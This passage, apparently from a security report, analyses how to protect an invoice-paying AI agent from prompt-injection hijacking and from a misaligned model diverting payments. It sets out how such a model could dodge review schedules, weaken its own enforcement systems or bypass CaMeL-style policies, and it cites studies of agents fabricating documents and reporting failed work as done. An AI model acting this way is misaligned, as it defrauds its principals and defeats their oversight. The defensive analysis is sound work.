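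A misaligned model that steals unpredictably is a partial exception. If it proposes the theft with probability q each time it faces the same situation, and the two runs are independent, only a fraction q of the thefts it proposes will recur. At q = 5 percent, 19 thefts in 20 would not recur in the rerun, and the judging model would at least have two account numbers to compare. But a model with a settled aim may well repeat its action when given the same history, so a company shouldn't rely on the runs differing.

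Output rewriting works better because it changes the harmful action itself. An editor that replaces the account number with the one on file also stops this theft, provided the agent can't alter the file. Rewriting is less reliable when the editor can't recognise the harm or has no record to correct it with. For example, if the agent pays a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, the account number is already right, so replacing it wouldn't stop the payment.

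### Using reruns after an incident

AttriGuard's weakness can help an investigator trace the cause of the theft. If weakening the email's instructions stops the theft, the email was probably part of the cause. If the theft continues, the investigator has more reason to suspect the model.

Deleting the email and restarting the agent is a crude version of this test. A replay like AgentSentry's is better, because everything except the suspect text stays the same. The company would need to have saved the agent's full input just before the payment, including every tool result, along with the model version and settings. It should also disconnect the tools so that the replay can't send the thief a second payment.

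The investigator can then run each version many times, which AttriGuard can't afford to do for every payment.

| Theft in reruns with the original email | Theft in reruns with the email made harmless | Likely cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Never | Hijacking | Forged bank details, a backdoor, or a misaligned model reacting to a cue |
| Usually | Usually | Misalignment | Planted text elsewhere, such as in memory, or a mistake the model keeps making |
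| Never | Never | Unclear | Rare behaviour, a changed model, or a model that recognises the investigation |

Chance is the first thing that can confuse the result. If the agent pays the stranger in 18 of 20 reruns with the original email and in none of 20 with the harmless version, the email clearly matters. If the counts are 3 and 0, the evidence is weak, because even if the email made no difference, all three thefts would fall in the runs with the original email about 12 percent of the time. Rare behaviour is even harder to test. A theft that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in 20 reruns, and the investigator would need 59 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

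Reducing the model's randomness doesn't remove this problem. He and colleagues set it to the minimum and still got different results from some repeated runs. They believe this is mainly because providers may send requests to different versions of a model or different computers. If an investigation starts a month after the theft, the provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

The second difficulty is that honest work also depends on outside text. The accounts agent has nothing to pay without an invoice, so deleting the invoice stops both honest payments and thefts. A more useful test keeps the invoice, changes only the suspect part, and counts only payments to the stranger's account.

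Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, offer a method for narrowing down the suspect text. They reveal the agent's history to the model one piece at a time and measure how likely the model is to take the action it eventually took. If ψᵢ is the log-probability of the action after the first i pieces, then piece i gets the score

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁.

The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring pieces. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the sentence alone makes the action likely.

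In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message, in which the user said that an expensive laptop had ended up saving money. The explanation is plausible, and no outsider was involved. But they tested only eight cases, all of which they had constructed, with one open-weight model whose probabilities they could read.

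For a suspected theft, the method has a more serious limit, because it can only score text in the agent's history. Some piece of text will get the highest score even if the cause is an aim in the model's weights. Suppose a genuine invoice raises the probability of the fraudulent payment from 0.1 percent to 60 percent, because the agent can't steal until there is something to pay. The invoice scores the natural log of 600, or about 6.4, and so appears to have caused the theft. But it would raise the probability of an honest payment by a similar amount.

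It would help to measure how much each passage favours the stranger's account over the one on file, much as ActGuard compares an unexpected tool with an expected one. An innocent invoice should raise the probability of paying either account by a similar amount, and so score close to zero. The investigator could also search the history for the stranger's account number. If the number appears in an email, someone outside may have supplied it. If it appears nowhere, the model probably got it from its training or made it up, which makes a planted instruction less likely, though the agent could have found the number by some route that the company didn't record.

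The third difficulty is a misaligned model that waits for an outside cue. Suppose the accounts agent steals only when an email mentions that the finance director is on holiday. If the investigator removes the email, the theft stops, as it would if the email had hijacked the agent. But the email is honest and contains no instruction. The investigator could reword the email or have a different person mention the holiday. If the theft still happens, and stops when the email says the director is back at work, the model is probably reacting to the opportunity. A backdoor with a fixed trigger might respond only to the original wording.

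An investigator can also try the same email on another developer's model, since many successful injections work on several models. If the second model also pays the stranger, the email probably contains the attack. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because the second model may just be better at resisting injections.

Asking the agent why it made the payment can't replace these methods. He et al. warn that a hijacked model may invent a justification for the payment, and a misaligned one has an obvious reason to lie.

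### Does the cause matter?

Pramod and colleagues treat a monitor's task as the same wherever the danger came from. AttriGuard's failure on the misaligned agent strongly supports this view when the aim is to stop a payment. AttriGuard decides what to block by testing what caused an action, and this lets the misaligned agent's theft through, while a monitor that recognises a theft can stop it without knowing the cause.

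But the cause can also be evidence about whether the payment is a theft. A payment of £18,400 to an unfamiliar account isn't obviously wrong, since suppliers do change banks. It looks much more suspicious if the agent proposes that account only when an email tells it to ignore the company's records. Action-framed monitors can use the same evidence if they see the email, but the email may also sway them. A rerun provides some of this evidence without relying on a model's opinion of the email. The model that weakens the text still has to read the email, and some of the adaptive attacks tried to persuade that model not to change anything, but none succeeded.

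The cause matters even more once the company has stopped the payment. If the company wrongly blames the email, it blocks an innocent supplier and leaves a misaligned model in charge of the accounts. Wrongly blaming the model means paying for a replacement that can be hijacked through the same mailbox. When a monitor flags a payment, a rerun can at least suggest where to look first. If the agent still makes the payment after the email's instructions have been neutralized, the company should suspend the agent before investigating the sender.

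## Spending a limited budget of human review

A company will usually want a person to review what happened before it suspends an agent or blocks a supplier, but people can review very little. Suppose the company now runs a fleet of accounts agents, all copies of one model, that take 100,000 actions a day. Its staff can review 100 of those actions, so the audit budget is 0.1 percent.

### What 100 reviews can catch

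If the staff choose actions at random, and always recognise a harmful one when they see it, their chance of catching at least one of m harmful actions is about

1 − (1 − 0.001)^m.

The chance of catching at least one harmful action is 0.1 percent if the model takes one and about 50 percent if it takes 700. A misaligned model that diverted one payment a day would divert 999 on average before it was first caught. At £18,400 each, those payments would total £18.4 million over nearly three years.

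A clean record doesn't prove much either. If reviewers check 100 random actions a day and find nothing wrong on the first day, the usual rule of thumb is that up to about 3 percent of all actions, or 3,000 a day, could still be harmful. After 30 clean days, the upper limit is still about 100 a day.

The company can do much better against outsiders, because outsiders can hijack an agent only through text it reads. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 of the day's actions after reading untrusted content, such as a supplier's email, and the other 98,000 involve only internal records. If all 100 reviews go to the 2,000 exposed actions, the staff have a 5 percent chance of catching a single hijacked payment, and a better than even chance of catching at least one if there are 14. But they will miss every misaligned action among the other 98,000.

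A split budget avoids that blind spot at a price. The first row of the table shows roughly what random review does.

| Reviews of exposed actions | Reviews of other actions | Chance of catching one hijacked payment | Chance of catching one misaligned action elsewhere | Chance of catching any of 700 misaligned actions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5% | 0.05% | 30% |
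| 80 | 20 | 4% | 0.02% | 13% |
| 100 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Moving a review from the exposed group to the other group makes it 49 times less likely to catch a given harmful action, because the other group is 49 times larger. That looks like a bad use of reviewers' time unless a misaligned action does far more harm than a hijacked payment, or catching one is far more valuable.

Concentrating reviews on exposed actions doesn't change the chance of catching any one of a misaligned model's thefts if the thefts are spread evenly over everything it does. About 2 percent of them would fall among the exposed actions, where the staff review 5 percent, so the overall chance is still 0.1 percent. Concentrating the reviews does harm only if the model steals mainly when it hasn't read outside text. A model could do that without seeing the review schedule, since it knows what it has read, and control researchers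 would assume that it does.

So the company should keep some random reviews elsewhere, even though they will rarely catch anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) similarly includes hidden random reviews of outputs that an automated auditor did not flag, so that errors the auditor missed can still be found.

Skipping harmless actions is better because it helps against both threats. If only 4,000 of the 100,000 actions send money, send a message or change a record, reviewers who pick at random from those 4,000 would have a 2.5 percent chance of catching any one harmful action, whether the model was misaligned or hijacked.

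### Deciding what counts as exposed

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* uses exposure to decide when an agent needs supervision. An agent shouldn't work alone if, in one session, it can process untrustworthy input, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. The accounts agent does all three, so the rule would require a person or another reliable check to validate its work.

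Software can assess exposure one action at a time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an agent whose software labels data as trusted or untrusted. It asks the user to approve a consequential action only if untrusted data may have influenced it or private data might reach the wrong people. The user can also endorse a source. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can read and endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a planted instruction, all ten actions may go wrong.

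*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that run commands on a computer. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, the system needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a standard set of command-line tasks. The agent's task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

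These savings are large, but both teams assume that the model is trustworthy. A misaligned accounts agent that has read only internal records could send a payment without triggering an approval request. When Kolluri and colleagues count approvals, they also assume that a person would grant them during honest work, so their figures measure interruptions avoided but not how well people decide.

Outsiders can also enlarge the exposed group. If they sent enough junk to create 20,000 more exposed actions a day, 100 reviews would cover 0.45 percent of the group instead of 5 percent. Memory enlarges the group too, because a June action based on a note from an April email is exposed even if the agent reads no email in June.

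### What one catch reveals

When a reviewer finds a hijacked payment, they can usually also find the text that caused it. The company can then block that text, trace the sender and search every other mailbox for the same wording. If one mailing hijacked 14 payments, finding any one of them could lead to the other 13 without more reviews, provided the outsider hadn't varied the text much.

A caught attack can also improve defences against different ones. After Apollo Research shared attacks that got past Auto Mode, Anthropic strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. Auto Mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Apollo wrote both sets, so the improvement might be smaller against another attacker's methods.

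Evidence of misalignment is harder to act on, but it applies to every copy of the model. Suppose the company had estimated a 1 percent chance that its model was misaligned, and a reviewer then found a payment to a stranger that no outside text could explain. If an honest model makes such a payment once in 100,000 actions and a misaligned one once in 1,000, the finding is 100 times more likely if the model is misaligned. The odds of misalignment go from 1:99 to 100:99, or about 50 percent. The company therefore has to consider stopping the whole fleet over one payment. It would be worth doing a few hours of reruns first to check that a planted text wasn't the cause.

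Catching a misaligned model once may end its thefts, whereas an outsider who is caught one time in 20 can carry on with a new text. This is the best argument for putting some reviews where they are 49 times less likely to catch anything. Whether those reviews are worthwhile depends on how likely the company thinks misalignment is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Why reviewers should be unpredictable

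If the staff always review payments above £10,000, a thief who learns this will take £9,999. Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began using game theory to analyse arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance.

An inspector wants to avoid wasting inspections on someone who is behaving, and a violator wants to avoid being inspected during a violation, so each can exploit a predictable plan by the other. Both therefore do best by randomising. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for how often to inspect when there are fewer inspections than days. For example, if there is one inspection for three days and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from getting away with it, the inspector should inspect on the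 first day with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/3 on the second day and 1 on the third.

The violator in this model can see when inspections happen, so after the single inspection it can commit violations on the remaining days without being caught. A fleet of misaligned agents might be able to do the same if reviews visibly delayed payments, because the copies could count the delays and know when the day's 100 reviews had been used up. The company can prevent this by giving each action an independent 0.1 percent chance of review, so that past reviews don't help predict future ones. The number of reviews would then vary, usually between 80 and 120 a day.

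*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds punishment to the problem. The defender, for example a hospital checking which patient records its employees open, can audit one of n targets. It chooses a probability of auditing each target and a level of punishment, which also hurts the defender. The adversary learns the plan and attacks the target with the best expected outcome for itself.

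A small example shows how this works. A thief can divert a payment of £20,000 or one of £5,000, and the company can review only one of them. If it always reviews the larger, the thief takes £5,000. If it tosses a coin, the thief goes for the larger and gains £10,000 on average. The best plan is to review the larger payment with probability p, chosen so that both are equally attractive:

20,000(1 − p) = 5,000p.

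This gives p = 0.8, and the thief expects £4,000 either way. If being caught also cost the thief £10,000, the company could review the larger payment two-thirds of the time, and the thief would expect to gain nothing from either.

The threat of punishment deters a misaligned model more than an outsider who hijacks one. A model that wants to keep pursuing its aim has a lot to lose if the company withdraws it, but an outsider loses only an email address. Reviews aimed at outsiders are therefore worthwhile only if they stop payments or expose the text used to hijack the model.

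Even where punishment works, a harsher penalty can lead to fewer audits without reducing violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* applies this result, known as the "paradox of penalties", to AI oversight. Suppose a review costs £20 and a missed theft costs £18,400. Reviewing a payment is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 20/18,400, or one in 920. If harsher penalties push the chance below that, reviewers save money by checking fewer payments, and theft rises again. A company can avoid this by fixing its review rate in advance and keeping to it even when reviews find no theft.

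Blocki and colleagues assume that the adversary learns the audit plan. This fits a misaligned model better than an outsider, though an outsider may learn something from repeated attempts. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) asks whether a defender needs to know if the attacker is watching. In a large class of games with one attack at a time, the best plan against an attacker who is watching is also a best response to one who isn't. This often doesn't hold when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an outsider can by sending mass email.

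The problem is simpler for stolen money, because the thief's gain is roughly the company's loss. The 80 percent plan limits the expected loss to £4,000 whatever the thief knows. A company that faces both adversaries can therefore plan for the better-informed one, but it will waste some reviews on actions that outsiders can't reach.

All this assumes that reviewers recognise a violation when they see one. In von Stengel's model, an inspection always catches a violation that happens at the same time. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) still lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem, and human review is quite noisy.

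### User confirmation and approval fatigue

An agent that asks the user to confirm a payment of £18,400 is also requesting a review before the money moves. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions because a user can catch an error whether it came from flawed reasoning, a misunderstanding or planted text.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91 percent of the test cases where it should have, including all of those that involved completing a financial transaction. But this safeguard relies on the agent to ask, as OpenAI trained it to, and a hijacked or misaligned agent might not. So the accounts agent's payment software, not the agent, should hold the payment until the user answers.

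Permission prompts also work only if users read them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers does. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

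The testers had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for switching its customers to Auto Mode. The decline may also be partly due to the fastest clickers reaching 50 prompts soonest. Still, 13.6 percent is very low for a command meant to look dangerous. If the company's reviewers did no better, the 5 percent chance of catching a hijacked payment would fall to 0.7 percent.

Many users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a short setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that prompts for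 single commands are the most common kind in real products and give the user the least information.

It might help to ask reviewers fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests, although the two rates don't measure the same vigilance because a user may reject a plan just to get a different design. But reviewing a plan before the agent opens its mail can't catch a hijacking that happens afterwards, and a misaligned agent can propose an honest plan and then depart from it, so someone still has to check the payment.

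*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource, and contrasts a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Its results come from modelling, so they don't show where between those numbers a real reviewer starts to fail. A company can test this on its own reviewers with a method described in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which is to send them proposals that are known to be wrong and that the software blocks before they take effect. Five of these a day would use 5 percent of the accounts team's review budget and provide about 150 test cases a month.

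*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people with the expertise to judge the work. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approval, which would rule out a clerk whose backlog shrinks with each payment they approve.

### When the agent's report leaves out the harm

A careful reviewer can still approve a theft if the agent's report is the only evidence. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents the researchers had compromised. In one of nine scenarios, an email assistant sent private information to an attacker and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

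Only 8.6 percent of those who had seen a general warning at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25 percent. 2.7 percent correctly described the attack. These people were trying to finish a task, so someone whose job was to look for fraud would probably do better. But the alert relied on the researchers knowing which outputs were suspicious, and real companies don't know that.

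Participants in the Gray Swan competition had to hide their attacks from the user, but agents also give misleading reports when nobody has attacked them. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models under pressures such as orders from an authority or broken tools, and found that some agents reported failed work as finished or left out limitations they knew about. In the worst cases in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that couldn't obtain a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and used it as a source. Someone reviewing accounts therefore needs to know who wrote a file called "supplier confirmation".

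The remedy for both threats is to show reviewers a record that the agent didn't write. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

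The team showed 80 volunteers requests like this in one of four formats. Half of the requests were harmful. All the added evidence came from a separate recorder of the agent's actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
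| User's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. In a real company, far fewer than half of the requests would be harmful, which would make it harder for reviewers to stay alert.

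The best format depends on what limits the company. If a person must confirm every large payment, the fullest display is worth the extra seconds. But if the staff have a fixed number of hours and far more actions than they can review, quick looks do better on these figures. At the median times, a reviewer could make about 221 decisions an hour with the short description, or 108 with the consequence stated. With the short description, the reviewer would stop about a fifth more harmful actions per hour, despite missing over half of those seen. But the volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and this advantage might not last over 200 decisions in a row.

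## Permissions, isolation and tracking where data came from

The company can reduce how much its reviewers have to check by removing permissions the accounts agent doesn't need. If the payment system sends money only to accounts already in the supplier records, the £18,400 can't go to a stranger, even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

### Least privilege, sandboxes and outgoing connections

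Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the access its job requires. The accounts agent needs to read the invoice mailbox and look up supplier records, but it doesn't need to read the finance director's mailbox or edit supplier records. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, although this is awkward for daily jobs.

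A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of a company's systems. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a strict version for agents that look after servers. Each session gets a fresh sandbox with no passwords or access tokens. The network allows connections only to a few named services, and the agent can change the servers only through a gateway that checks each request. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent tries to do, which is close to assuming that the model is misaligned. The paper includes no measurements of how well the design works.

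Limits on outgoing connections can contain a model that nobody has hijacked. In the UK AISI hacking exercise where Mythos 5 affected real organisations, a sandbox with no outside connection should have confined the model to the simulated network, whatever it was trying to do.

A permitted connection can still carry stolen data. The accounts agent has to send email, so a rule that allows connections to the mail server also lets the agent email the price list to a competitor. The company would need a narrower rule, such as a list of approved recipients.

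None of these limits depends on why the agent acts. The carry-over argument is simplest here because the payment system only checks an account number against a list and reads no text that could change the result.

The check must stay out of the agent's reach. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply an old standard called the "reference monitor", which requires a check that programs can't bypass or tamper with and that is small enough for people to verify. The accounts agent can't edit the bank's software, but an AI company's coding agents may help maintain the systems that enforce their own limits. A misaligned one would have the motive and the inside knowledge to weaken those systems.

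It also matters who writes the rules. A system called Progent checks every tool call against fixed rules, which a language model can write. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open-weight agent, and the attack success rate fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack they wrote to get past the defence succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, though they tried only one such template. If the model writing the rules is misaligned, it can write rules that permit theft, and Progent will then allow it.

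### Firm limits and probabilistic ones

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief separates deterministic controls from probabilistic ones. Deterministic controls include sandboxes, restrictions on which files an agent can open, and limits on outgoing connections. They enforce the same rules every time, whatever the agent's input contains. Probabilistic controls include classifiers that check an agent's input, output or internal activity for signs of an attack. They make attacks less likely to succeed but will miss some.

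The Forum counts the model and the software that runs it in a loop among the layers that fail unpredictably. It considers the tools and the environment where the agent runs better suited to firm controls. It recommends combining firm controls with less predictable ones, because firm controls alone may reduce the agent's usefulness too much.

A strictly enforced limit can still be a bad one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several defences on 13 simulated office and industrial tasks. In the harshest test, the simulated model always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack in a library. Severe actions included running commands on a computer and changing the settings of industrial equipment.

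| Defence | Runs in which an attack succeeded | Runs with a severe action |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings to the model, labels on outside text and an attack detector | 100% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% |
| Simple checks on the details of each call | 92% | 62% |
| Stricter checks on the details | 62% | 8% |
| Only the calls that the task needs, with limits on confidential data | 23% | 0% |
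| Human approval with no firm limit | 100% | 100% |

The simple checks were as deterministic as the strict ones but did no better than a list of permitted tools, because the attacker could vary the details until something passed. Human approval failed because the simulated reviewer sometimes missed a harmful request, and the model could keep asking. When the software automatically refused every request after the first in each run, severe actions fell to 17 percent. Both results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave.

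The 23 percent of attacks that got past the tightest limit did harm through permitted actions, such as putting false information in a report the agent was supposed to write. The same thing happened with real models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 84 percent of runs, but the tightest limit let 7.7 percent of attacks succeed, all of them on a task that involved reporting a pressure reading.

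With a smaller and more error-prone model, this limit also raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 50 to 71 percent, because it blocked the model's own unauthorised actions. A limit like this can work without anyone knowing what caused the behaviour.

The always-obedient model is only a partial stand-in for a misaligned one, because its attacks came from a library written for outsiders. A model with its own aims might find more harmful uses for its permitted actions. The tight limit would check those actions in the same way, but the zero in the table covers only the attacks in the library.

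### A design that expects the worst of the agent

The company ARYA Labs designed *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* on the assumption that an agent may be injected, compromised through its software suppliers, misaligned or simply wrong. The kernel is a separate program that has to approve each consequential action. It sits on the only route to that action, so the agent can't skip it. If the kernel doesn't answer, the action doesn't happen, and the agent can't start without the kernel. The kernel also keeps a signed log that outsiders can verify, using a key whose private half the kernel doesn't hold.

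Some commercial products instead run inside the agent's own software, which has to call them before it acts. If the agent finds a way to act for which nobody added that call, nothing checks the action.

ARYA Labs tested the kernel on a replica of its own self-improving AI system, using an adversary built to escape. The adversary tried to modify the system 1,000 times. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts on safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, it blocked 300 more attempts, including the harmless ones. None of the 6,240 exchanges with the kernel in a separate campaign bypassed it.

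These results are weaker evidence about the accounts agent than they first appear. ARYA Labs tested a deterministic world model, not a language model reading email. It ran the tests itself, hasn't yet commissioned an outside red team, and assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key. A fixed rule that refuses an attempt once will refuse the same attempt every time, so the variety of attacks matters much more than the count of 704.

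The company also has a computer-checked proof, but it covers only the code that decides whether requests may proceed when the kernel has been failing. The proof doesn't show that the operator's rules are good. If those rules let the accounts agent pay any account up to £20,000, the kernel will approve the £18,400 theft and add a correctly signed entry to the log.

### How CaMeL would pay the invoice

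Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025, when Google DeepMind was looking for a defence that didn't rely on a model resisting planted instructions. CaMeL bases permissions partly on where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL and describes how it works.

Suppose the clerk asks the system to pay this week's invoice from the paper supplier, using the account on file. A planner, a language model that sees only the clerk's request, writes a short program to find the invoice, get the amount due, look up the supplier's account and send the payment. The planner finishes writing before any part of the system opens the email.

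A second language model, called the quarantined model, reads the email. It has no tools and can return only the information the program specifies, which here is an amount. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It also labels every value with its source and who may read it.

| Value | Where it came from | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The clerk's request | The clerk |
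| £18,400 | The email, through the quarantined model | Anyone who can email the company |
| Account number | Supplier records | Staff who can edit the records |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and where its values came from, then allows or refuses the call.

A planted email can now do much less. It may fool the quarantined model, but the program accepts only an amount from that model, so the email can't supply a thief's account number. It could still change the amount to £81,400. To catch that, the company would need a policy that checks the amount against the purchase order.

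If the clerk had asked for payment to whatever account the invoice listed, the program would take the account number from the email too. Separating the two models wouldn't prevent this, but the number would still carry a record of its origin, and a policy on the payment tool could block the payment. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete, so a careful payment policy doesn't protect outgoing email.

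### Two sets of results

CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks in its original tests, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, and that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

He and colleagues, who built AttriGuard, found much higher overhead when they ran CaMeL against four fixed attacks. The table averages success rates over those attacks, but its times and token counts come from only one of them.

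| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11 | 12,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 165 | 127,000 |
| Llama 3.3, no defence | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 14 | 23,000 |
| Llama 3.3, CaMeL | 37.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 105 | 90,000 |

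CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks, a loss of at least a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete. It used about five times as many tokens overall, according to He and colleagues, though input tokens alone rose about fourfold with Llama and more than tenfold with Gemini. Under attack, Gemini completed almost as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, because the undefended agent also failed many tasks once hijacked.

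The gap between the two studies probably comes partly from the models they used. The original figures are for OpenAI's o3, and a planner has to be good at programming to write a working plan for data it can't see.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most defences of this type only on fixed attacks, and that such tests once made many other defences look strong. CaMeL's result of zero is more convincing than the same result from a filter would be, because it follows from how the system is built. But it doesn't cover every leak, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated some indirect ones.

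### When the planner is misaligned

CaMeL keeps outside text away from the planner, but it can't stop a misaligned planner from pursuing its own aims. For example, such a planner could write the stranger's account number into the program itself, without getting it from an email. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension treats values the planner writes as trusted, so a policy that refuses account numbers from untrusted sources would let this payment through.

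A formal treatment shows the same gap. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference runs the same plan under the same checks, but its model never obeys outside text. Let L(agent) be the pairs of secrets that an attacker could tell apart by sending the agent text and watching what it sends out, and define L(reference) in the same way. Put simply, the agent is "relatively secure" if

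L(agent) ⊆ L(reference).

An injection must not reveal anything that the plan couldn't already reveal. Dongol's example is an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An email that tricks the assistant into sending the calendar reveals nothing extra, because a genuine request would have worked too. But an email that gets it to send a password reset code does reveal something extra, so the assistant fails the test.

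Suppose a misaligned planner writes a plan that emails the company's price list to a competitor. The reference agent runs the same plan and leaks the same list, so L(agent) is no larger than L(reference) and the agent passes. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because Dongol explicitly leaves the planner's correctness out of scope, but it means "secure" here refers only to security against injection.

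Some of CaMeL's policies still constrain a misaligned planner, because the interpreter enforces them and the planner can't change the records attached to data.

| Policy | Against a planted email | Against a misaligned planner |
|---|---|---|
| The account number must not come from an email | Works | Fails if the planner supplies the number |
| The account number must match the named supplier's record | Works | Works |
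| No payment may exceed £20,000 | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Only named people may receive supplier data | Works, apart from indirect leaks | Works, apart from indirect leaks |
| A clerk must approve the payment | Depends on the clerk | Depends on the clerk |

The top two rows look almost interchangeable against prompt injection alone. A company also worried about misaligned models should choose the second, because it checks the account number against a reliable record rather than only ruling out one bad source. The supplier's name must also come from the clerk's request, or the planner could name a different supplier.

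The indirect leaks in the fourth row are more worrying when the planner is misaligned, because the planner writes the program. Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that even the number of times a program repeats a harmless step can reveal something about private data.

CaMeL does offer some protection against misalignment. A misaligned quarantined model can return false information, but it has no tools, so it is no more dangerous than a hijacked one. The planner has to write its plan as a program, which the company can inspect before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension automates part of that inspection. For example, it can reject any plan that disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval. It then sends the planner a description of the problem so that the planner can correct the plan. This feedback is sensible with an honest planner,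 but it would also teach a misaligned one what the checks look for, so the company should log and review rejected plans.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An outsider needs all three to steal data through an agent, because the untrusted content carries the outsider's instruction and the communication channel sends the private data out.

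Meta's Agents Rule of Two bars an agent from working without supervision if it processes untrusted input, can access private data or sensitive systems, and can communicate externally or make changes. This is broader than Willison's version, which doesn't include access to sensitive systems or the ability to make changes.

A misaligned model doesn't need untrusted content to leak data, because it already has a reason to act. Access to private data and an outside channel may be enough. Removing untrusted content therefore helps prevent hijacking but may not stop a misaligned model from leaking data.

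| What the company removes | Effect on hijacking | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Outsiders have no way to steer the agent | Almost none |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Little to steal or damage | Little to steal or damage |
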